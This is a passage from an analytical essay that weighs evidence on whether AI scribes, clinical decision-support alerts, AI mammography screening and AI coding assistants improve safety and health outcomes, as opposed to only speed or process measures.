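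The logs also show that notes became 7% longer while the time clinicians spent on each one fell by 21%. Less typing presumably explains much of the drop, but the figures don't show whether clinicians also read the text less carefully, which would matter for safety. Clinicians filed 21% of the rated notes unchanged, either because the drafts were correct or because clinicians missed mistakes in them.

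### What evaluations of scribes leave out

Ekstrom mapped what researchers measured in six published deployments. She counted a topic as systematically measured if they used a validated questionnaire, data from the record system, or a structured audit of the notes.

| Topic | Measured systematically | Clinicians' or patients' impressions only | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
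| Clinician satisfaction | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Quality of the narrative in the note | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fairness across languages and groups | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ekstrom's map may overstate the evidence even in its first row, efficiency. Her rule for that row requires logged time, yet she lists surveys and interviews as the only data sources for two of the five deployments in that cell. The map also has no row for injuries. The closest row is the quality of the narrative, where an audit against recordings would have counted, but no deployment had published one. Five of the six deployments had no data on individual patients, and the sixth had a little, so nobody could have linked minutes saved to what happened to patients.

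Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations and did all the scoring herself, so we can't tell from her map what is typical. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a larger scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* with similar findings. The review covered 52 studies of scribes from 2023 to 2026, only four of which were randomised trials. Few researchers had formally audited notes for accuracy. Their audits found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. Almost no one had graded errors by the harm they could do.

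The reviewers propose a checklist called REDI-ADS. Its first tier requires technical testing and an explicit classification of errors before a hospital deploys a scribe. The second requires the hospital to show that the scribe fits safely into clinical work, that patients consent, and that someone monitors safety long term. Evaluators who followed the checklist would at least collect data on errors, but they would still need a comparison with notes written without AI to tell whether the scribe had added errors.

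There is also little evidence on how health services introduce scribes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that University of Edinburgh researchers screened 1,333 search results on the subject and kept 27 articles, of which 13 were empirical studies.

### What an audit of 565 notes found

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Most of the consultations came from two research collections, one of British primary care visits with actors as patients and one of American clinic visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40.

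The researchers used language models to search the notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on eleven of the passes and for any other error on the twelfth. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, then each compared every candidate with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 candidates remained, and 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one.

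Many of the findings duplicate each other, and the number of distinct errors is probably nearer 265. Of the 617 findings that the reviewers graded, they judged 476 likely to change treatment or affect safety. One note halved the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had prescribed. Another listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen that a patient took for period pain. A third recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. If that patient were having a heart attack, a doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin. Two of the products also added made-up physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations.

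Some of these errors might not occur in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patients' records, so they sometimes made up a name, a sex or a date that a connected system would have supplied. Without these errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. But real consultations are longer and messier than those in the collections, and Ekstrom cites evidence that accuracy falls as visits become more complex.

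The audit covers drafts that no clinician had checked and signed. The 31.3% is therefore an error rate for drafts, and the number of errors that would have reached a patient's record is unknown.

### How the review standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and compared four ways of reviewing them.

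| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if at all defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | Reject if at all defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes are the same in every row. Changing the instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%, and changing the model under the same strict instruction roughly doubled that share.

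Fox and colleagues do not treat any of these as the true rate. The strict count may be too low. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected, mixed in with upheld ones, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flagged item.

The review standard also affects which errors an audit finds. Omissions made up 23% of all errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they compare it with. A reviewer can check an invented drug against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and a model told to reject anything debatable will reject many omissions. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the candidate errors from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search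 for omissions. Such an audit could therefore make a scribe that omits facts look safer than one that invents them.

Fox and colleagues note that NHS England requires organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no official standard for measuring it. They cite a supplier's research team that cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. That definition may be better, but a hospital comparing one supplier's 9.1% with another's 35.2% could be looking at equally good products whose errors were defined differently.

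Very lenient or very strict standards can also hide real differences. If a reviewer flags 97% of one scribe's notes, another scribe can hardly do worse on that measure. In the audit, the worst product's share of upheld candidates was about four and a half times the best product's under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times under the lenient one. An evaluator testing whether a scribe adds errors should choose a standard under which the rate could rise or fall, and apply it to both sets of notes.

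### Comparisons with notes that clinicians write

An error in 31% of notes would not be an argument against scribes if clinicians made errors in as many notes by themselves. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes to compare, and they acknowledge that decisions about adoption depend on this comparison.

EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised cases. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher on all ten.

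This is evidence against assuming that scribes write better notes than people, but weaker evidence about harm, because the raters scored qualities such as organisation and thoroughness. The scale they adapted also performed badly in a study of 220 emergency department notes cited by Fox and colleagues. Two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07, so a score depended far more on the rater than on the note. People who write up five set cases for a study are also probably less rushed than a family doctor at the end of a full clinic.

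Palm and colleagues (2025) counted something closer to errors. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, Palm's team found hallucinations, statements with no basis in the visit, in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. The supplier's own staff wrote the study, which makes a result unfavourable to their product more credible. But the raters answered only one yes-or-no question about each note, and Fox and colleagues suspect the standard was loose because a fifth of physicians' notes were rated as containing hallucinations. Fox and colleagues' own figure of 31.3% is similar only by coincidence, because they also counted omissions and excluded anything minor.

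If the 11-point gap is real, it is a better guide to added risk than either rate alone. But the gap that matters to patients is the one that remains after clinicians review and sign the notes. Review might remove most of the scribe's extra errors, or only the obvious ones, leaving those that look plausible.

Medical records were far from error-free before AI scribes. An earlier survey for Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found that one in four adults had noticed mistakes in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. This figure can't be compared with an error rate per note, because it is a share of people, many of whom have hundreds of entries in their records.

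### Do scribes prevent errors by reducing burnout?

The best argument that efficiency gains improve safety is that scribes reduce burnout, and burnt-out clinicians make more errors. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, who criticise the lack of safety evidence, agree that a complete evaluation must weigh this possible benefit against the new risks.

There is fair evidence that scribes reduce burnout, though the largest reported drops are probably overstated. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, the clinicians had volunteered, about 40% did not complete both surveys, and at five of the six systems the scribe's supplier sent the questionnaire.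 UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* gives a larger drop, from 51% to 29%, among physicians at two other systems. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians with burnout fell from 47 to 40 out of 79, which chance could explain.

The randomised trials are more convincing. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group, and in Wisconsin, clinicians with the scribe were less exhausted. Participants knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for it may have influenced their answers. Still, scribes probably bring some relief.

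That relief does not seem to come mainly from saving time. At UCLA, physicians with DAX improved by 2.83 points on a burnout and stress scale that runs from 10 to 50, but did not save significant time. Physicians with Nabla saved time and improved by 2.69 points. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. If so, minutes per note are a poor surrogate even for burnout, and a hospital that wants to know about burnout should ask its clinicians directly.

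The link between burnout and errors is harder to establish. The research Ekstrom cites relies on clinicians' own reports of their errors. A burnt-out doctor may judge her work more harshly and report more errors without making more. A serious mistake can also cause burnout, and an understaffed clinic can cause both. If any of these explains the correlation, relieving burnout will prevent fewer errors than the correlation suggests, and perhaps none. Exhaustion probably has some effect on accuracy, but the argument depends on how large that effect is.

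Suppose, with invented error rates, that clinicians without burnout leave 2 harmful errors per 100 notes, burnt-out clinicians leave 4, and burnout causes the whole difference. If a scribe reduces burnout by as much as Olson and colleagues reported, then

errors before = 0.519 × 4 + 0.481 × 2 = 3.04 per 100 notes

errors after = 0.388 × 4 + 0.612 × 2 = 2.78 per 100 notes

The scribe prevents 0.26 errors per 100 notes, a reduction of about 9%. If it also introduces one harmful error that the clinician misses in every 380 notes, that cancels the benefit. A higher rate would be an example of the surrogate paradox, with burnout as the surrogate.

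A scribe might also affect care by changing how clinicians think. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that doctors sort information and test ideas as they write notes, and may do less of this when software writes the notes. They cite a project in which a language model drafted assessments of patients before anaesthesia. Experts rated most drafts positively but judged that about one in six would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or could not remember the patient at the next visit. These are anecdotes, but rested doctors could have such problems as much as tired ones.

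Researchers could test the conclusion directly by counting errors in signed notes written with and without a scribe. The UCLA trial already had randomised groups and about 72,000 visits. Auditing about 240 notes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Palm and colleagues found, by a standard sample-size calculation. The investigators would also have had to record a sample of the control group's visits, because auditors need a recording to tell what a note has left out.

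### Where to look for harm

In their February 2026 editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call for evidence on what happens to patients when clinicians use scribes, compared with other ways of taking notes. They suggest that little such evidence exists because many scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices, so regulators do not demand safety data, and because suppliers gain little by publishing it.

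In August, *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) agreed with them but argued that evaluators should pay more attention to what happens after a clinician signs the note. Another doctor may read it, a referral letter may summarise it, and other AI tools may take it as input. The next medication list may repeat a wrong drug dose, for example. Sorin and Klang propose following each error from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later documents, and checking whether anyone corrected it and whether it affected care.

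Comparing patients' outcomes would show the net effect of a scribe, including any errors that less tired clinicians avoid, but serious outcomes are rare and have many causes. Tracing errors needs fewer patients and could reveal where a hospital should add a check. But a list of harms traced to scribes can't show whether there would have been more harm without them. As Sorin and Klang point out, clinicians already spread mistakes by copying old text into new notes, so researchers would also have to trace errors in notes written without AI.

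Tracing omissions also requires the recording of the visit, which suppliers usually do not keep for long. In Hawaii, the supplier deleted recordings after 30 days. In the study by Olson and colleagues, the supplier erased them after what they call a short grace period. Patients have good reason to want recordings deleted. But if a symptom missing from the note leads to an emergency admission three months later, nobody can check whether the patient mentioned it. A hospital could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer.

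Software is not yet a good substitute for a human reader when checking notes for errors. Fox and colleagues found in a companion study that language models could distinguish notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly reliably, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with omissions. The best method detected 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones.

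Safety therefore depends heavily on the clinician who signs the note. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, and the regulator's reasoning relies on the clinician's review. At a workshop the regulator held, participants warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Clinicians could then miss a larger share of the errors that a more accurate scribe still makes.

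The watchdog Healthwatch England began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told its local branches that scribes were putting mistakes in their records. The report quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, as saying that more is known about the "outputs (minutes saved)" than about what those minutes make possible.

The watchdog has also warned about specific errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that 27 different scribes are in use in the English health service, and that patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another turned a scan result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, into a diagnosis of demyelination by dropping the word "null".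 According to the Guardian's *Doctors' AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong, NHS watchdog warns*, the hospital corrected the record only after the patient, who worked in the health service, queried it.

These cases show that errors can survive a clinician's review and distress patients. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many notes the 27 scribes wrote or how many errors went unreported. The sample is also biased, because a patient who reads that she has a serious disease will ask about it, but she is less likely to notice that the note leaves out a symptom she mentioned in passing. Hospitals could log every correction that patients request and whether a scribe drafted the note, then compare correction rates for notes written with and without a scribe, although patients who know that software wrote a note may read it more closely.

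## Do faster diagnosis and treatment with AI lead to better health?

Researchers have rarely followed patients in studies of AI scribes, but have done so more often in studies of clinical decision support, software that warns or advises a clinician about a particular patient. These tools usually speed up care or find more disease, and a few have probably saved lives. For many others, nobody has measured whether patients live longer or feel better.

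### How often researchers measure patients' health

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies that compared care from clinicians using an AI tool with ordinary care. Six were randomised. Reported improvements in care included earlier antibiotics and more diagnoses of weak heart function. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those was randomised. Taj and colleagues therefore have moderate confidence in the evidence on processes of care and low confidence in the evidence on patients' health.

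They describe the process gains as consistent across all nine studies, which slightly overstates the results. In one of the trials, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Health outcomes are even scarcer in research on point-of-care imaging, in which health workers use portable devices such as handheld ultrasound, often where there are few specialists. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20 studies by the most advanced outcome each one measured. Three went no further than the software's accuracy, and 13 (65%) went no further than process outcomes, such as time to diagnosis. The other four recorded what clinicians did in response. None of the 20 measured patients'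 health.

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI tools. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. One tested a tool for doctors treating children with asthma. Doctors estimated that they spent 3.5 minutes reviewing a child's records with the tool and 11.3 minutes without it, but the number of asthma attacks did not change significantly. The trial had 184 patients and could have missed a modest effect, but it still shows that a large time saving may be weak evidence of better health.

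*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) counts diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment as clinical outcomes, whereas Wadie and colleagues put diagnostic accuracy at the very bottom of their scale. By the review's definition, 34 of its 54 randomised trials reported only clinical outcomes and another 17 reported both clinical and organisational ones, which seems to contradict the evidence above. In one of the trials, software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review counts this as a clinical outcome, although the trial did not show that fewer people got cancer.

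The reviews also cover different tools. Ceccarelli and colleagues include 22 trials of chatbots and adaptive programs, many of which patients use themselves. Several of these trials measured depression or pain, which are health outcomes. A tool's effect on health is easier to measure when the tool is the treatment than when it advises a doctor, who may not act on the advice.

Papers in this literature often label outcomes loosely. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) lists early diagnosis as a "patient-important" outcome, alongside death and hospital admission. None of the 11 trials it covers collected patients' own reports of how they felt. When a paper reports that AI improved "clinical outcomes", readers need to check which outcomes the trials measured.

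### Sepsis alerts and time to antibiotics

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills about 11 million people a year. An AI sepsis alert scans hospital records for early signs and warns staff. Its developers hope patients will get antibiotics sooner and fewer will die. Hospitals also track the sepsis "bundle", a set of steps such as blood tests, antibiotics and fluids that staff should complete within a few hours.

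Time to antibiotics is a plausible surrogate for survival, but most of the evidence for it is observational. In a Dutch randomised trial called PHANTASi, ambulance crews gave antibiotics to some patients with suspected sepsis before they reached hospital. Early treatment did not significantly reduce deaths within 28 days among the trial's 2,672 patients. In a talk covered by The Hospitalist, one of the investigators said the result might differ in countries where ambulances take longer. MDedge's *Prehospital antibiotics improved some aspects of sepsis care* quotes another objection, that the trial included people with an infection but no organ damage, who presumably had less to gain. Speed may still matter for the sickest patients, but time to antibiotics is not a validated surrogate for survival.

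An alert also has to come early enough to speed up diagnosis or treatment. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a widely used model from the records company Epic reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. The figure fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors order when they already suspect a serious infection.

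*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, found that only 3 of 11 studies evaluated more than the accuracy of the warnings. The table below shows five studies that reported deaths. Two come from the review by Taj and colleagues: a randomised trial of alerts to doctors and pharmacists, and a study of an alert called TREWS. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert called COMPOSER. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested automated pages to clinicians whose patients were at risk of missing the bundle. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) used a language model to check records and tell doctors whether they had completed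 the bundle.

| Tool | Comparison | Process | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to doctors and pharmacists (598 patients) | Randomised | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours v 3.0 | No significant difference |
| Automated pages (1,377 patients) | Randomised | Full bundle for 22.7% v 17.1% | 8.4% v 8.3% |
| Feedback from a language model (301 patients) | Randomised by doctor | Full bundle for 82.9% v 70.1% | No significant difference |
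| TREWS (6,877 patients) | Alert confirmed within three hours v not | Part of the comparison itself | 3.3 points lower after adjustment |
| COMPOSER (6,217 patients) | After v forecast from before | Full bundle for 53.4% v 48.4% | 9.5% v 11.4% |

Deaths fell in the two non-randomised studies but did not clearly fall in the three randomised trials, which were too small to show whether the alerts save lives. With the automated pages, an extra 5.6% of patients received the full bundle. If the bundle halves a patient's risk of dying, that increase would lower the death rate from 8.3% to about 8.1%. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 220,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

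One randomised result does suggest that patients benefit. In the trial of alerts to doctors and pharmacists, the median patient in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. But Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither hospital deaths nor length of stay differed significantly, and the trial took place in a single hospital, so the finding needs repeating.

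The trial of feedback from a language model shows how a process measure can improve without much change in care. The largest difference was in one step of the bundle, a large dose of fluid, which was missed for 13.2% of patients in the comparison group and 1.7% in the feedback group. This difference of 11.5 percentage points is nearly as large as the difference in overall compliance. Boussina and colleagues describe this step as sensitive to documentation, so some doctors may have learned to record the fluid better rather than give more of it.

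### Why answered alerts are a poor comparison

The TREWS study is the best-known evidence that AI can prevent sepsis deaths. Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) reported that patients were 20% less likely to die "because" the system caught symptoms earlier. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but the investigators did not randomise patients. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time. Because both groups had the alert, the difference in deaths is not an estimate of the effect of installing TREWS.

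Patients whose alerts get a quick answer probably differ from the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while the other half have confusing symptoms and 20% of them die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for obvious cases and 40% of those for confusing ones. Even if quick confirmation helps nobody, the death rates will be

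confirmed quickly: (400 × 10% + 200 × 20%) / 600 = 13.3%

not confirmed quickly: (100 × 10% + 300 × 20%) / 400 = 17.5%

That is a 24% lower death rate with no benefit from the alert. The TREWS investigators adjusted for differences between the groups, but only for factors they had recorded. A quiet shift with enough nurses might also lead to faster responses to the alert and better care. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias from such confounding as serious.

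Confounding can also hide a benefit. In *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, a study of 1,559 Norwegian patients, 13.6% of those who got antibiotics within an hour died, compared with 5.9% of those who waited two to three hours. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so the antibiotics probably didn't cause the higher death rate.

The COMPOSER study avoids this problem by comparing all sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments switched on the alert. Deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop that chance could easily produce. The reported benefit of 1.9 points comes from a statistical model that forecast a rise in deaths to 11.4% without the alert. More than half of the benefit is therefore the forecast rise, not the observed fall. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the alert had been running for just five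 months.

Better compliance with the bundle can't explain much of the lower mortality, although Boussina and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason. Compliance rose by 5 percentage points. If those extra patients had an average risk of dying (11.4%), preventing every death among them would have lowered mortality by only about 0.6 percentage points. The alert may have helped in ways the bundle doesn't capture, such as closer attention from nurses, or something else may have changed at the same time.

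Two other studies provide stronger evidence that warnings can save lives. One, which Taj and colleagues also reviewed, covered general deterioration, not only sepsis. An American health system introduced an AI warning at 19 hospitals in stages, with nurses monitoring the scores remotely. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals using the warning than at hospitals that didn't have it yet. This comparison doesn't depend on who answered the alert, though hospitals that started early may have been better run.

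*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* randomised the order in which 45 Saudi wards switched on a sepsis alert. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple fixed rule, not AI, so the result supports early warning in general more than any AI product.

Sepsis alerts can also cause harm that time to antibiotics and sepsis deaths don't measure. Only about a fifth of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, according to figures from Taj and colleagues. At 235 alerts a month, roughly 190 would be for patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study these patients, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

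### Alerts for heart disease

Only one randomised trial in Taj and colleagues' review found that AI reduced deaths. It randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan to test software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The software warned the doctor when it predicted that a patient in the AI group was likely to die soon. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients.

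Most of the benefit was among patients whom the software had classed as high-risk. The warnings concerned those patients, so a benefit should appear there if the warnings work. Taj and colleagues treat this pattern as a reason for caution, but a better reason is that several of the investigators had a financial interest in the system, as Hadida Barzilai and colleagues note. Other teams should repeat the trial, but it is good evidence that an alert can improve survival.

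A second Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients, tested AI software that uses ECGs to find people whose hearts pump weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the software and 1.1% without. Death rates within 30 days were almost equal, at 4.3% with it and 4.5% without. The extra diagnoses involved only 0.4% of patients, so even very effective treatment would hardly have changed the overall death rate. A month is also a short time for heart drugs to work. A more basic weakness is that the investigators changed the trial's main outcome and updated the registration after they had finished collecting data.

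Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. In 22 of them (71%), AI significantly improved the main outcome, which was usually a process measure. In the pooled trials of decision support based on heart images, AI reduced major cardiac events by 26% (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). Cardiac events are a health outcome, so this result suggests that better use of images can help patients. But they rate the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low, partly because many of the trials were at risk of bias.

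Some tools don't affect anyone's health because staff don't act on them. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a Danish trial of software that listened to emergency calls and identified 85% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts often disregarded them. They recognised 93.7% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers who received no alerts, and the difference was not significant. In an American trial, software suggested diagnoses missing from patients' records. Clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and later measures of care quality did not improve significantly.

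### Breast screening in Sweden

Over time, researchers running a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening have reported outcomes more closely tied to women's health. They randomised about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest.

Interim results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This helps a screening service that is short of radiologists, but it isn't evidence of safety, because the workload would have fallen just as much if the software had given cancers low scores and the single radiologist had missed them.

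Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then reported how many cancers each group missed. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and did not produce more false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

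These figures can be combined to show where the higher detection rate came from. For every 100 cancers in the standard group, a group of equal size screened with AI would have had about 118:

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Found between screenings | 26 | 23 |
| All cancers | 100 | 118 |
| Share found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Screening with AI found 21 more cancers, but only three fewer appeared between screenings. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, who then has surgery or other treatment she didn't need. We can't tell from a higher detection rate how many of each kind were found. The next round of screening would help, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers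 earlier, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the women already screened with AI.

Interval cancers are a better guide to health than the detection rate, because screening failed to catch them in time and they tend to grow quickly. The result is reassuring about safety, since radiologists did far less reading with no sign of more missed cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, let alone prevents deaths.

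Nobody yet knows how AI-assisted breast screening affects deaths. Most women in a screening trial never develop breast cancer, and most who develop it live for many years afterward, so researchers would have to follow a very large number of women for a decade or more to find out. By then, hospitals would probably be using different software.

### A language model that checks clinicians' decisions

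A study in Kenya counted clinicians' mistakes directly. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reviews the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Clinicians there see many patients and have few specialists to consult, so a second opinion might be especially valuable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not.

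In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These error reductions are much better evidence about safety than a time saving.

Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors, but their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better at follow-up. This may be because most people who visit a primary care clinic have minor illnesses and recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. A tool could prevent a few serious injuries without noticeably changing the share of patients who report feeling better.

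Better notes may also explain part of the drop in errors. The physicians judged each visit from its records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. If a clinician asked about a child's breathing but forgot to write it down, a prompt might improve the visit's rating without changing the care. Recordings of some visits would show how much of the improvement was in the care itself.

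If the tool prevents serious harm, the difference in health between patients treated with and without it should be largest in the visits where it gives its most serious warnings. Researchers could concentrate on those visits, as the Taiwanese ECG trial made possible for patients classed as high-risk. They would need to run the tool in the comparison group without showing clinicians its warnings, record which visits would have triggered one, and follow the patients in both groups.

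## Is software written faster with AI also safer?

The physicians in the Kenyan study counted the mistakes in each visit. Studies of AI coding assistants rarely measure anything that close to harm. Most count output, even though software companies keep a record of every change their developers make.

### From commits to users

A *commit* is a set of related code changes that a developer records together and can later undo. A *pull request* proposes adding commits to the main version of a program, and colleagues can inspect it before it is merged. A *release* is a numbered version packaged for users. Anyone who cites counts of commits, pull requests or releases as evidence of safety is using them in place of data on outages, lost data and vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Even a vulnerability is a proxy for a security breach, because attackers may never find it.

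Writing code faster could plausibly make software safer, because a team can repair a vulnerability sooner and may have more time for testing. But much of the extra code never reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and two later kinds of coding agent wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

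Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers launched more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A 180% rise in commits is therefore a poor measure of how much more software people use. It is an equally poor measure of how much more risk they face, because a flaw in an app can't harm users if no one installs it.

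### Developers misjudge their own speed

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Clinicians with AI scribes also reported saving more time than the logs recorded.

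The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no change. These estimates probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and supports this explanation, finding a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

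Self-reported gains are still much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

If developers misjudge their speed, which they experience directly, we should trust their impressions of security even less. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would assess security, but nobody produced a fully secure program in either condition, and many did not realise theirs was insecure. Because everyone failed, this result can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less safe.

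### What a revert rate detects

In June 2025, a software company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that growth. The researchers' main estimate is that it increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

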